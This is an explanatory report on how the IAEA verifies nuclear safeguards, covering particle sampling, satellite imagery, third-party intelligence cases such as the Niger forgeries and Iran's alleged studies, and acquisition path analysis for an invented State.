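The share of uranium-235 in a particle shows how far the uranium has been enriched. Particles enriched above the declared level are strong evidence that something is wrong with the declaration if they come from a plant declared to make only reactor fuel. Depleted particles can also be a sign of enrichment, which always leaves depleted uranium behind. But an unusual level may come from the feed rather than the process, as it did in the Australian sample.

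Uranium-234 can help identify the enrichment method, because centrifuges enrich it along with uranium-235, while electromagnetic and laser separation can separate the two. Its share also varies slightly between ores, which may help trace where the uranium came from. Uranium-236 forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron in a reactor without splitting, so finding it means at least some of the uranium has been through a reactor. Uranium-236 from foreign material can remain in an enrichment plant for years and contaminate later batches, so its presence does not prove that the State reprocessed fuel.

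Plutonium is much easier to date than uranium. The americium method that exposed North Korea's extra reprocessing campaigns can work on a single particle. A one-micrometre plutonium particle has roughly 10 billion atoms. If 0.5% of them are plutonium-241, which has a half-life of about 14 years, about 2.4 million turn into americium in the first year.

For uranium, the equivalent clock is the decay of uranium-234 into thorium-230, with a half-life of about 245,000 years. In a 90% enriched particle, about 1% of the atoms are uranium-234:

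new thorium atoms per year = 1.3 × 10⁸ × 0.693 / 245,000 ≈ 370

An instrument that registers 1% of these thorium atoms would count fewer than four for each year of a particle's age. It would count 37 in a ten-year-old particle, giving an error of at least 16%, or more than a year and a half. A natural uranium particle produces only about two thorium atoms a year, too few to determine its age. The IAEA's 2025 report describes uranium particle dating as a capability that its laboratories are still developing. Even an exact date would show only when the uranium was last purified, not when the particle reached the building.

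Isotope ratios also do not show how much material was produced, because a gram and a tonne of the same uranium shed particles with the same ratios. The number of particles on a surface depends on leaks, ventilation and cleaning as well as output.

### Iran's workshop and the imported centrifuges

In February 2003 Iran showed the Agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, the enrichment plant it was building at Natanz, which an Iranian opposition group had made public the previous August. Iran said it had developed its centrifuges itself, using simulations and without testing them on nuclear material. This was hard to believe because Iran was already installing them. The claim also mattered legally, since Iran would have had to report any test with uranium hexafluoride.

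The Agency suspected that tests had taken place at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran acknowledged that the workshop had made centrifuge parts but said that no nuclear material had been there. Because Iran had not signed the Additional Protocol, inspectors had no routine right to sample a workshop without declared material. Iran gave them only limited access in March, let them see the rest in May and refused to allow samples in June. When Iran agreed to sampling in August, the inspectors noticed that considerable building work had been done since their first visit. Iran said that it was converting the site from a storage facility into a laboratory. The Agency warned its Board that the changes might affect the samples.

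Meanwhile, inspectors had taken baseline swipes at the pilot plant at Natanz before any uranium had gone into its centrifuges. The swipes should have been free of enriched uranium but contained particles of two types of highly enriched uranium. Iran now said the particles had come in on centrifuge parts it had imported through middlemen. This may have been true, but it contradicted Iran's claim that the programme was home-grown.

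The Kalaye results followed in September. Despite the building work, the samples contained both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything in Iran's declared stock. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium hexafluoride between 1998 and 2002, reaching an enrichment of 1.2%. The tests had used 1.9 kg of imported gas that Iran had earlier said was lost from leaking cylinders. Iran made the admission partly because the samples had made its earlier account much harder to maintain, and partly because the Board had set a deadline of the end of October for full disclosure.

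Iran's admission did not account for the highly enriched particles. If Iran had made them, it had a far more advanced programme than anyone had found. The Agency compared samples from different parts and buildings, and at first the pattern did not fit Iran's account well. Imported parts carried both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, but parts made in Iran carried mostly low-enriched uranium. One room at Kalaye was contaminated mainly with uranium enriched to 36%, but the imported parts carried only negligible traces of it.

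To test the explanation, the Agency needed samples from the supplier. The designs and parts had come from the network of A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme. In May 2005 Pakistan sent centrifuge components to Vienna, where the Agency took swipe samples from them. That September the Agency told the Board that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's statement that most of the highly enriched uranium had come from abroad. It could not reach a definitive conclusion about all the contamination, particularly the low-enriched uranium.

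The samples helped to expose a lie about the tests with uranium, but the most alarming particles probably did not come from Iranian enrichment. In 2003, it would probably have been wrong to treat them as proof that Iran had produced bomb-grade uranium. Reaching this conclusion took two years and the help of a country outside the NPT, which no safeguards agreement could have compelled to cooperate.

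### Contamination, clean-up and delay

Inspectors can contaminate the sites they sample. In Iraq, a scientist from an American national laboratory apparently left particles from his home laboratory at several sites, and colleagues later collected them as evidence. Samples can also pick up radioactive material already in the environment. Those from Iraq contained caesium from the Chernobyl accident, and one building's concrete contained almost as much natural uranium as minable ore. A State could also spread material deliberately to confuse inspectors, although this would probably make them search harder.

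A guilty State can also blame contamination, since second-hand equipment and visiting scientists can explain almost any particle. The Agency can test this explanation by checking whether the mixture of isotopes on the equipment matches the mixture at its supposed source. A consistent pattern across many swipes is much stronger evidence than a single particle, which provides little to compare.

Even thorough washing of a building is unlikely to remove every particle, and inspectors learn where to look for the rest. The Agency has since found uranium particles at a bombed site in Syria and at undeclared locations in Iran. But in all these known cases, cleaning failed or came too late. A State's successful clean-up may leave nothing on record, so nobody can work out how often cleaning succeeds.

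Delay gives a State time to clean or rebuild a site. This hinders detection less where particles have spread widely, as at Kalaye, than in a small laboratory that the owners can strip to the walls. Some nuclear work also releases very little material. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a small, carefully built enrichment plant with good filters, making enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, could be quite difficult to detect. A finished reprocessing plant that has never run releases no nuclear traces.

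Environmental sampling depends above all on inspectors knowing where to swipe and being able to get there. A clean swipe from one building is no evidence about another. In Iran, the IAEA stopped all its verification work in the field in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026), and better mass spectrometry cannot make up for the missing samples.

### Wide-area sampling

One way to reduce the need for a tip-off would be to sample a whole region. Article 9 of the Additional Protocol provides for this "wide-area environmental sampling", in which the Agency collects air, water, soil, plants or smears at a set of places to draw conclusions about a wide area. A State that cannot give access to one of these places must make every reasonable effort to offer an alternative. However, the Agency may not ask for access until it has consulted the State and the Board has approved the technique and the procedures for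 using it. The Board appears never to have given this approval.

The Agency tried the method in Iraq in the 1990s, under Security Council authority. Every two years, its inspectors sampled water, sediment and living things at 50 points on the country's rivers. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that this gave a high probability of detecting any significant plutonium production. Rivers collect traces from a large area, and because they flow one way, inspectors can follow a finding upstream. River sampling is less useful for finding enrichment plants, whose traces are hard to detect in water, and in dry regions, where there may be too little rain to wash particles into the rivers.

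Under some conditions, air sampling can detect a plume of gas hundreds of kilometres from its source. But a reprocessing plant may release most of its gas in short puffs, when workers chop up a batch of fuel, and the wind may carry a puff between two stations. A monitoring network therefore has to be dense and run all the time. Even then, analysts need weather data and models to work out where a plume came from.

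A rough calculation shows why cost has been such an obstacle. Iraq covers about 438,000 square kilometres. Placing one air station in every 50 by 50 km square would require about 175 stations, and changing each filter weekly would produce some 9,100 samples a year, about 15 times as many environmental samples as the Agency now collects worldwide. Precise analysis cost several thousand dollars a sample in 1995. At $3,000 each, the laboratory bill for Iraq alone would be about $27 million a year, excluding the cost of the stations and the staff to visit them. Cheap screening could cut the bill considerably, but the laboratories would still have to receive and sort the filters.

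The Office of Technology Assessment considered air monitoring very expensive and river monitoring more practical, though in need of further trials. Its cost estimates are old, and better instruments may have changed the comparison. Still, a network that covers a whole country mostly samples places where nothing is happening. If the Agency already has reason to suspect a particular valley or industrial estate, a few samples there will usually be a better use of its laboratories.

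## Satellite images, open sources and intelligence from other States

The IAEA supplements the State's declaration and inspectors' findings with outside information when deciding where to take samples or ask for a visit. Some of this information is public or for sale, such as satellite images, scientific papers, customs figures and news. The rest, which the Agency calls third-party information, comes from other States, often from their intelligence services. IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* describes third-party information as a very small part of what the Agency has, and the State's own reports as the great majority. These proportions are by volume, and one report from another State can matter more than thousands of routine accounting entries.

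### Satellite imagery

The images the Board saw in 1993 came from the United States. The Agency now gets its own from commercial operators, and a section of its Department of Safeguards analyses them. In the sharpest commercial images, each pixel covers about 30 cm of ground, so a six-metre lorry is about 20 pixels long. Analysts can tell a lorry from a car, follow the construction of a building, notice a new fence or power line, and compare a declared site map with the actual site. They cannot see what a lorry is carrying or what happens inside a building.

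Cameras also need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud, although their images are harder to interpret. Comparing radar images of a site from different times can reveal that someone has moved vehicles or disturbed the ground. The IAEA reported in 2025 that it was using radar images, satellites that frequently return to the same place, and images streamed online.

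The IAEA acquired 936 commercial satellite images in 2018. It reported 1,951 for 2019 and 1,264 for 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The 2023 total was 1,768, or about five a day. That would be enough for weekly images of 34 places, so the Agency still has to choose where to look. It can concentrate its effort in an emergency. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it acquired 157 images of Japan in less than three months, 130 of them donated.

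In 2016 the head of the imagery section told the IAEA's magazine that satellite images were especially important for places the Agency could not enter. Iran has since become the main example. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the Board, reports that analysts noticed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 60%. On 6 February 2026 the Agency told Iran what it had seen and asked to check the tunnels and count the material. Iran refused the same day, saying the site had come under military attack. The images gave the Agency a precise reason for its request but could not show whether the vehicles were removing uranium or clearing rubble.

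Satellite imagery helps even less when the Agency does not know where a site is. Iran told the Agency in June 2025 that it had another enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel's attacks began. In November 2026 the Agency still did not know the plant's exact location, according to the Associated Press report *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

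### Papers, news and trade

Scientific papers can show what a country's researchers are able to do, who works with whom and which laboratories have particular equipment. In 2004, publications by Egyptian nuclear scientists led the Agency to ask about experiments that Egypt had not reported. Papers are poor evidence of a secret plant, however, because a State can forbid its weapons scientists to publish. News reports, company websites and government tenders can reveal a new building or an unusual purchase, though many news stories merely repeat each other.

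Trade data can point to the next step of a programme before anyone has built it. Customs statistics, however, may show that a country imported vacuum pumps worth a certain sum, but not whether the pumps went to a dairy or a centrifuge hall. Orders and enquiries are more informative because they name a buyer and give specifications. After A. Q. Khan's supply network came to light in 2004, the Agency set up a small team to study covert nuclear trade. It asks governments to put it in touch with companies that have received suspicious enquiries, including ones they turned down.

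Goldschmidt (2008), in *IAEA Safeguards*, gives an example from his time as head of the Department of Safeguards. In 1998 Iran signed a contract with a Russian supplier for laser enrichment equipment for use at an undeclared site. The Agency's experts thought the system could have made highly enriched uranium if the supplier had delivered the whole package. The contract therefore revealed more about Iran's plans than the equipment alone would have. Goldschmidt argues that both the exporting and the receiving State should report all transfers of Annex II equipment, and that exporters without a protocol could report them under the IAEA's Statute.

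### From an item to a question

The Agency uses software to collect many of these items from open sources, and an analyst then checks each one and decides whether it matters for safeguards. The IAEA reported progress in using machine learning for this work in 2025, and an increase in the alerts that analysts receive about new developments. Its account gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many relevant items the software misses. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes the use of such tools on satellite images and published text, and raises the risk that AI will also produce convincing fake information.

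The Department of Safeguards also has a chatbot based on a large language model. It runs offline on the Department's own premises, which keeps confidential data away from outside companies. The Agency describes it as a tool for internal processes and administrative support, and does not claim that it assesses States.

Suppose an analyst finds a tender for equipment that a State's declared plants do not need. Colleagues compare it with the declaration, export reports, earlier inspection results and images of the buyer's site. If they still cannot explain the purchase, the Agency writes to the State. In 2019, for example, it asked Iran about possible undeclared material and activities. IAEA (2025) reported that it had based the requests on Article 69 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which lets it seek clarification of a State's reports, and on Article 4.d of the Additional Protocol. It also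 gave Iran detailed grounds for its questions.

### Testing information from another State

The Agency describes only in outline how it handles third-party information. It validates each item, compares it with other information and raises any doubts with the State concerned. The two best-known cases show more about how it tests such information.

To judge whether a document is authentic, the Agency needs to know who wrote it, how the supplying government got it and what has happened to it since. Governments often withhold some of this information to protect an informant. Analysts can also check whether the names, dates, job titles and technical details fit together. Errors do not prove forgery, because real officials make them too, and a skilled forger may leave none.

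Independent evidence is usually more convincing, provided that it really is independent. Suppose the Agency gives an allegation a 10% chance of being true, and then receives a report that is four times as likely to exist if the allegation is true as if it is false:

odds = (1 : 9) × 4 = 4 : 9, or about 31%

Two more reports of the same quality from independent sources would raise the odds to 64:9, or about 88%. If all three governments are relying on the same document, the probability stays at 31%.

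The remaining way to test an allegation is to ask the State about it. An innocent State may have records that quickly settle the matter, and a guilty one may give an answer that inspectors can disprove. But silence is hard to interpret, because a State may refuse to discuss a true allegation to hide its work, or a false one on principle.

### The Niger documents

In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome copies of letters and an agreement for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tonnes of uranium a year. She had obtained them from a man who traded in information. One significant quantity takes about 6 tonnes of natural uranium, so each year's delivery would have been enough for some 80 if Iraq had had an enrichment plant. Washington had been receiving reports of the deal from Italian intelligence since late 2001. In January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress, citing the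 British government, that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

The Agency had asked the United States for its evidence in December and received copies of the documents on 4 February 2003. According to a 2004 report by the US Senate's intelligence committee, American officials included a caution that they could not confirm the reports and had questions about some of the claims.

The Agency's Iraq team found the errors quickly, some of them with an ordinary internet search. A letter dated October 2000 carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another, supposedly from Niger's president, cited a 1965 constitution instead of the one adopted in 1999. The team also compared the letterheads, formats and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and outside experts agreed with its findings.

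Iraq said that its ambassador to the Vatican had visited Niger in February 1999 as part of a tour of African countries, and suggested that the visit might have led to the story. The Agency interviewed the ambassador. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic and that these specific allegations were unfounded.

Support from other governments was weaker than it looked. According to the Senate report, the United States learned in early March that France had based its initial assessment on the same documents. Britain said it had separate intelligence about an Iraqi approach to Niger, and the Butler Review, an official British inquiry, accepted this in 2004. The Agency's finding discredited the claim of a sale but did not rule out such an approach.

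The Agency did well to identify the forgery in about a month, although the task was made easier by names and dates in the documents that anyone could look up. Its correct finding was not enough to prevent the invasion of Iraq, which began less than two weeks later.

### The "alleged studies" on Iran

In mid-2005 American officials showed the Agency's senior staff material that they said came from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. It included more than a thousand pages of reports, letters and engineering drawings, as well as videos. The Agency called the work described in this material the "alleged studies". Part of it concerned how to make uranium tetrafluoride, or "green salt", an intermediate in making the gas used in centrifuges. Other papers described tests of high explosives and changes to the nose cone of the Shahab-3 missile that would let it carry what looked like a nuclear warhead.

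The documents about Iran contained no error as obvious as the one in the forged Niger papers, which included a letter signed in the name of a foreign minister who had left office long before. Much of the material described unpublished technical work, and the Agency could not visit the places mentioned in it without Iran's cooperation. Agency staff questioned the United States about the sources and the forensic checks it had made. They found that the documents were detailed, broadly consistent with each other, and included the kind of everyday correspondence a real programme would generate. ElBaradei nevertheless told the Board in 2009 that the Agency had limited means of authenticating them independently.

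Under a work plan agreed in August 2007, Iran promised to examine the documents and give its assessment. The Agency showed Iran some of them in early 2008, but had received much of the material only in electronic form and was not allowed to hand over copies. In May 2008 Iran sent a 117-page reply that called the documents forgeries, and its officials pointed to flaws in their form, such as missing secrecy stamps. Iran also conceded that some of the people, organisations and activities mentioned in them were real, but said that the work was for conventional weapons or civilian purposes. For example, it admitted developing fast-acting detonators of a type that can be used in nuclear weapons.

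The Agency meanwhile looked for other evidence. By November 2011 it had information from more than ten member States, including records of purchases, payments and travel. It had also met a foreign explosives specialist who had worked in Iran, and had studied his publications. In an annex to that month's report, Director General Yukiya Amano judged the information credible overall. The annex described a structured weapons programme before the end of 2003 and suggested that some of the work might have continued after that.

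The case stayed open until 2015, when Iran agreed to answer the remaining questions as part of the nuclear deal with six world powers. Inspectors visited two workshops named in the missile documents and found that their features matched the descriptions. At Parchin, a military site where the Agency suspected that Iran had tested explosives in a large steel chamber, Iran said the building had been a chemical store. Sampling and satellite images did not support this. The images also showed that Iran had done extensive work there since February 2012, after the Agency asked for access. The Agency said this work had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened.

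In his final assessment of 2 December 2015, Amano concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued later. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. The Agency found no credible signs that Iran had diverted nuclear material for this work or continued it after 2009. It considered the green-salt design technically flawed and worse than what Iran's declared programme already had. Two weeks later the Board closed its consideration of the matter.

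The Agency therefore confirmed much of the account without authenticating every document. The flaws in the green-salt design could mean that somebody planted the document, or that a small secret team produced it without access to the civilian programme's experts. The workshops and Iran's admissions are harder to explain if the whole collection was fabricated. Papers that Israel took from Iran's nuclear archive in 2018 later supported the claim of a weapons programme, though they too came from a government with an interest in the result.

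### Dependence, selection and secret evidence

Few States can intercept messages, recruit informants in a foreign weapons laboratory or operate the best satellites, and those that can may choose what they share. Under Article VIII.A of the Statute, each member should provide information that would be helpful "in the judgment of the member". A government may therefore report on a rival and stay silent about an ally, or wait until a disclosure suits its policy. The United States told the Agency about the suspected Syrian reactor only in April 2008, seven months after Israel bombed it, and ElBaradei publicly complained about the delay.

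Intelligence services can also pass on false information, sometimes by accident. In 2000 the CIA used a Russian scientist to deliver deliberately flawed plans for a nuclear weapon component to Iranian officials in Vienna. The operation was meant to mislead Iran, but it also meant that weapon plans later found in Iranian hands could have come from the CIA.

Paying for information is another risk. In November 2026 the US military offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends*. Such a reward may attract insiders, but also people selling false information, like the man behind the Niger documents.

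The Agency's main reply is that it uses little third-party information and checks all of it. After member States pressed the Secretariat to explain its evaluation methods, the IAEA (2014) added that it was working within the existing legal framework. Checking protects against crude fakes but does little about States choosing what to share, because analysts can only test the reports they receive. Commercial imagery and the Agency's own trade research are a better remedy, since they let it look at countries nobody has accused, but neither can replace an informant inside a secret programme. The Agency does depend on other States' intelligence, but this is still preferable to the practice before 1991.

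Iran's stronger complaint was that it could not keep or properly examine some of the evidence. Someone accused on the basis of a letter will want to study the original, its paper and its electronic history. In 2009 the Agency itself told the Board that restrictions by some member States were making detailed discussions with Iran more difficult, and ElBaradei asked those States to let the Agency share more. The Agency could not release the documents without the suppliers' permission, and the suppliers had reason to be cautious because a single page may reveal who copied it.

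The restriction made it harder for Iran to prove a forgery, but Iran knew the names of the people and workshops involved and could have responded by arranging interviews and visits well before 2015. A fair rule would bar the Agency from drawing an adverse conclusion from a document unless the State has seen enough of its substance to respond. Iran received detailed information in 2019, which suggests that such a rule is workable.

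### Leaks and the fear of attack

Information also flows from the IAEA to other States. Inspectors learn where a State keeps its nuclear material, how its plants are laid out and who runs them. A hostile government could use this to plan sabotage, assassinations or an air strike.

Inspections have been misused before. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM, the UN body responsible for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, as cover for eavesdropping on Iraq's leadership. They also reported that it had used this intelligence to help choose targets for the air strikes of December 1998. UNSCOM was separate from the IAEA, but the affair damaged trust in inspections and contributed to UNSCOM's replacement in 1999.

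Iran has long accused the IAEA of exposing its scientists, several of whom have been assassinated since 2010. In September 2026 Iran's mission in Vienna complained that the Director General's public statements gave material to people with hostile intentions, according to Mehr News Agency's *ايران*. The Los Angeles Times reported that Iran wrote to the Agency in November about the American reward and asked for assurance that information on its programme would not be "disclosed, misused or exploited". On 15 November Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said that the request to inspect bombed plants was "likely aimed at assessing the effectiveness of American weaponry", implying that inspectors' findings could guide further attacks. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Reza Najafi, said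 that holding Iran responsible for the disruption of monitoring meant blaming the victim.

The Agency relies on confidentiality as its defence. Its Statute forbids staff to disclose what they learn in their work, and the Additional Protocol requires a strict regime, approved and reviewed by the Board, for protecting secrets. Under INFCIRC/153 a State can also keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors may examine it. These rules protect information held within the Secretariat better than information in the reports it circulates. The Associated Press saw the confidential November 2026 report on Iran the day the Agency sent it to member States.

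No public evidence shows that IAEA inspection data guided the attacks of 2025 or 2026. The United States and Israel have their own satellites and intelligence, and anyone can buy images of surface damage. But inspectors could report what satellites cannot see, such as whether an underground hall is usable or whether the uranium in a tunnel is still there. In November 2025 the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's enriched uranium, including its location. The United States receives these reports, so Iran would be giving a government that had bombed it details that could help it strike again.

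Gharibabadi's argument is therefore plausible for the bombed sites, but it does not justify keeping inspectors out indefinitely. It applies less to the 13 declared facilities that escaped damage in June 2025. In the months before early June 2026, Bushehr was the only one of these the Agency could access. The Agency and the Board could reduce the danger by leaving precise locations and damage out of the reports they circulate, and stating only whether inspectors had accounted for the material. Other governments would then have to trust the Secretariat with details they could not check, and Iran would not be satisfied if it believed that the Secretariat itself was leaking.

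## How the Agency evaluates a State as a whole

Everything the IAEA learns about a State, from routine accounts to intelligence reports, goes to a State evaluation group, a small team in its Department of Safeguards. The Department has one group for every State with a safeguards agreement. A country officer from the division that inspects the State leads the group, and the other members specialize in the kinds of plant and information that matter there.

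Before 1991, inspectors judged each plant separately. Now a State evaluation group checks whether everything the Agency knows about a State is consistent, and plans the inspectors' work accordingly. The Agency produced its first State evaluation report in 1995, and since 2004 it has called this approach the "State-level concept". The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes the concept in detail. The Secretariat wrote it after some governments questioned the concept.

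### A year's work on one State

In 2014 the IAEA said that each year it received, for all States combined, about 700,000 accounting entries, 2,100 declarations under the Additional Protocol and 150 reports of enquiries that nuclear suppliers had turned down. Staff check each report for errors and then compare it with others. If one plant reports shipping 20 fuel assemblies, another should report receiving them. If two States run a joint research project, their declarations should match. Analysts also check a State's declared depleted uranium against a directory of radiotherapy centres, because radiotherapy machines may contain depleted uranium as shielding.

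The group also compares the information with the Agency's "physical model" of the fuel cycle, a reference work that Secretariat staff and outside experts began writing in the 1990s. The model describes the known processes for each step from uranium ore to weapons-usable material. It also lists signs that a State is using or developing each process, such as special equipment, dual-use goods, training and waste products, and grades them by strength. For example, a device that turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms would be a strong sign of electromagnetic separation, while a large electricity supply would be a weak sign because many factories have one.

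With the physical model, the inspectors who puzzled over Tarmiya's electricity supply in 1991 could have looked up which enrichment processes use that much power and what other signs to check for. But the model covers only processes that somebody has thought to include, and several weak signs together may still have an innocent explanation.

When something does not fit, the Agency asks the State about it, even if the problem is only an arithmetic error in the accounts.

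The group writes a plan for the year's inspections and desk work. After each activity, it judges whether the activity achieved its purpose and adds follow-up work if necessary. It then drafts a State evaluation report with a proposed conclusion. Colleagues in the same division review the draft, and the division's director approves it. A Department committee then examines it and makes a recommendation to the Director General, while a separate section checks the quality of the work. Once a year, the Director General reports the conclusions for all States to the Board, and the Agency publishes a summary.

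These reviewers can catch a careless argument, but they all work for the Secretariat, and the group that plans the inspections also judges their results. A group that has found nothing for ten years may stop looking in the places where a problem would show up. The Agency tries to limit such biases with training and set methods of analysis. Outsiders can't judge how well this works, because the evaluation reports are confidential.

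### From checklists to acquisition paths

From the late 1980s, the Agency followed a rulebook called the Safeguards Criteria, which listed what inspectors had to do, and how often, for each type of plant and material. The aim was to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of natural or low-enriched uranium within a year.

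The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) explains that these deadlines were set on the assumption that a State might already have everything else it needed to make a bomb. A country with one research reactor and hardly any chemical industry therefore got much the same inspections as an industrial power with the same reactor. The Criteria also listed activities without their purposes, and the IAEA acknowledges that its staff came to focus on completing the list.

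Analysts begin an acquisition path analysis by listing every technically plausible way a particular State could obtain material for a bomb, and they divide each path into steps. They do not consider the design of the weapon or judge whether the State wants one.

In 2019 the Secretariat began a project to make these analyses more consistent from one State to another. It finished the project in 2023 and the resulting internal procedure in 2024. As the IAEA described it in 2025, the group now works as follows:

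1. It estimates how long the State would need to complete each path. For a secret plant, it uses a standard model plant with fixed times for processing one significant quantity, and assesses whether the State has the industry, equipment and knowledge to build and run it. For a declared plant, it estimates how quickly the State could misuse it.
2. It classes the path as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more).
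3. It applies a "coverage goal", which sets how strongly the Agency should guard against the path. Goals are highest for short paths that involve sensitive material, such as separated plutonium, or sensitive processes, such as enrichment.
4. It sets a "technical objective" for each step, such as detecting the removal of spent fuel, and gives each objective a performance target. Together, the targets have to meet the path's coverage goal.
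5. It chooses inspections and desk work that will meet the targets efficiently, and decides how often to do them.

The group records its choices in a "State-level safeguards approach", an internal document that needs the approval of the head of the Department.

The Agency has not published the formula by which it combines the targets. If the steps offer independent chances of detection p₁, p₂ and so on, the arithmetic would be:

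chance of detecting the path = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

The Agency needs to notice only one step to detect the path, so a 50% chance at each of two steps would give it a 75% chance overall. This assumes that the chances are independent. They may not be, because a government that can keep inspectors away from one place can probably keep them away from another.

### Paths for an invented State

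Suppose a State called Norland has four light-water power reactors, each on its own site. It imports their fuel, enriched to 4.5%, and stores the spent fuel in ponds. It also has a small nuclear laboratory with a hot cell, and a capable chemical industry. It has never built an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The Agency does not publish the times it uses for particular paths, so the times assigned to Norland's paths are only plausible guesses.

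Norland's quickest source of bomb material is its spent fuel. A typical fuel assembly starts with about 460 kg of uranium, and about 1% of the spent fuel is plutonium. Two assemblies therefore hold some 9 kg, slightly more than a significant quantity. Norland could build a secret reprocessing plant to extract it, which might take three years. It could also misuse the laboratory's hot cell. If the hot cell can process 1 kg of spent fuel a day, extracting 8 kg of plutonium takes:

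time = 8 kg / (1 kg a day × 0.01) = 800 days, or about 2.2 years

Both are medium-term paths. But if the Agency estimated that the hot cell could process 2 kg a day, it would expect the second path to take only 400 days. It would then treat that path as near-term, set a higher coverage goal and carry out more inspections.

The fresh fuel is harder to use because Norland would have to enrich it further. The formulas for natural uranium also work for this fuel. Suppose the secret plant enriches it to 90% and leaves tails at the natural level of 0.711%. One significant quantity then requires:

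feed = 27.8 × (0.90 − 0.00711) / (0.045 − 0.00711) ≈ 655 kg

work = 27.8 × V(0.90) + 627 × V(0.00711) − 655 × V(0.045) ≈ 1,280 SWU

The feed is less than two fresh fuel assemblies, and enriching it takes about a quarter of the 5,400 SWU needed when starting from natural uranium. A plant with the output that Iraq planned for its 1,000 centrifuges could finish in about eight months, compared with almost three years from natural uranium. This is still a long-term path for Norland, which would first have to learn to make centrifuges and then build the plant.

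| Path | Length | Activities at declared places | Search for undeclared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel to the laboratory's hot cell | Medium | Cameras on the ponds, random inspections, swipes in the hot cell | Access to other laboratory buildings at two hours' notice |
| Spent fuel to a secret reprocessing plant | Medium | Cameras on the ponds, random inspections | Purchases of reprocessing equipment, images of industrial sites |
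| Secret uranium targets in a power reactor, then secret reprocessing | Medium | Seals on the reactor, checks of operating records | Signs of target manufacture and reprocessing |
| Fresh fuel to a secret enrichment plant | Long | Counts of fresh fuel, comparison with the supplier's reports | Purchases of centrifuge parts, scientific papers, visits to resolve questions |
| Undeclared uranium to a secret enrichment plant | Long | None | Uranium trade and mining, purchases of centrifuge parts |
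| Undeclared uranium to a secret reactor, then secret reprocessing | Long | None | Satellite images, exports of graphite and heavy water |

The same work often covers several paths. Three of Norland's six paths need a secret reprocessing plant, so a good search for such a plant helps with all three. Inspectors can also combine tasks, for instance by checking the fresh fuel when they visit the spent-fuel pond.

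Even a long path may give the Agency little warning, because Norland can choose the order of the steps. It could spend six years secretly building an enrichment plant and remove the fresh fuel only when the plant was ready. It might then need less than a year to finish. The length of the path would give the Agency more warning only if it noticed the early, undeclared steps.

Performance against the targets is also hardest to measure at those steps. Suppose cameras and inspections give an 80% chance of detecting that spent fuel is missing, and desk work gives a 30% chance of detecting a secret reprocessing plant. The chance of detecting the path is then 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 86%. For undeclared uranium and a secret enrichment plant, with a 30% chance at each step, it is only 51%. The Agency can base the 80% figure on tests of its cameras and the number of assemblies it checks. It has no comparable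 way to establish the 30% figure, because nobody knows how many secret plants have escaped detection.

For undeclared steps, performance targets serve partly as a work schedule. According to the IAEA, they determine how often the group reassesses a State's ability to enrich uranium, build reactors and reprocess fuel. Regular reassessment is useful, but it is a measure of the Agency's effort and only a weak indication of its chance of success.

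### The broader conclusion and fewer inspections

For a State with a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, the Agency can conclude only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. With both agreements in force, it can reach the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. According to the EU (2026), the Agency has reached this conclusion for 75 States.

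To reach the broader conclusion that all nuclear material in a State remains in peaceful activities, the Agency must have done enough verification work, evaluated all its information about the State and dealt with every question it has identified. It must have found no indication that the State has diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities. If the Agency has not finished evaluating possible undeclared work, it limits its conclusion to declared material. This does not mean that it suspects the State of anything.

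The broader conclusion rests on a serious search that found no evidence to the contrary, although it is worded as a statement of fact. How reliable it is depends on the Agency's record of finding hidden work. It covers only one year, and the Agency has to renew it annually. It also doesn't mean that a State has always complied. Libya, which gave up a secret weapons programme in 2003, was one of the 53 States to which the Agency applied lighter safeguards in 2014 based on this conclusion.

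The Agency calls this lighter regime "integrated safeguards", meaning the best combination of measures under the two agreements. It first applied them in Australia in 2001. The case for them is clearest with spent fuel. Under the Criteria, the Agency checked spent fuel every three months because a State with a secret reprocessing plant could extract the plutonium quickly. If the Agency has good reason to believe that no such plant exists, it can check less often, because a State without one would need much longer to turn diverted fuel into a weapon.

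In Norland, quarterly checks at four reactors would mean 16 visits a year. Under integrated safeguards, inspectors might make six: one scheduled visit to each reactor and two more to reactors drawn at random. If they draw from all four reactors each time, any one reactor has a 1 − (3/4)² = 44% chance of at least one random visit, and its operators would not know when to expect it. Cameras that send their data to Vienna can cover some of the time between visits. According to the IAEA, 278 remotely monitored camera and radiation systems were working at 123 facilities by the end of 2013.

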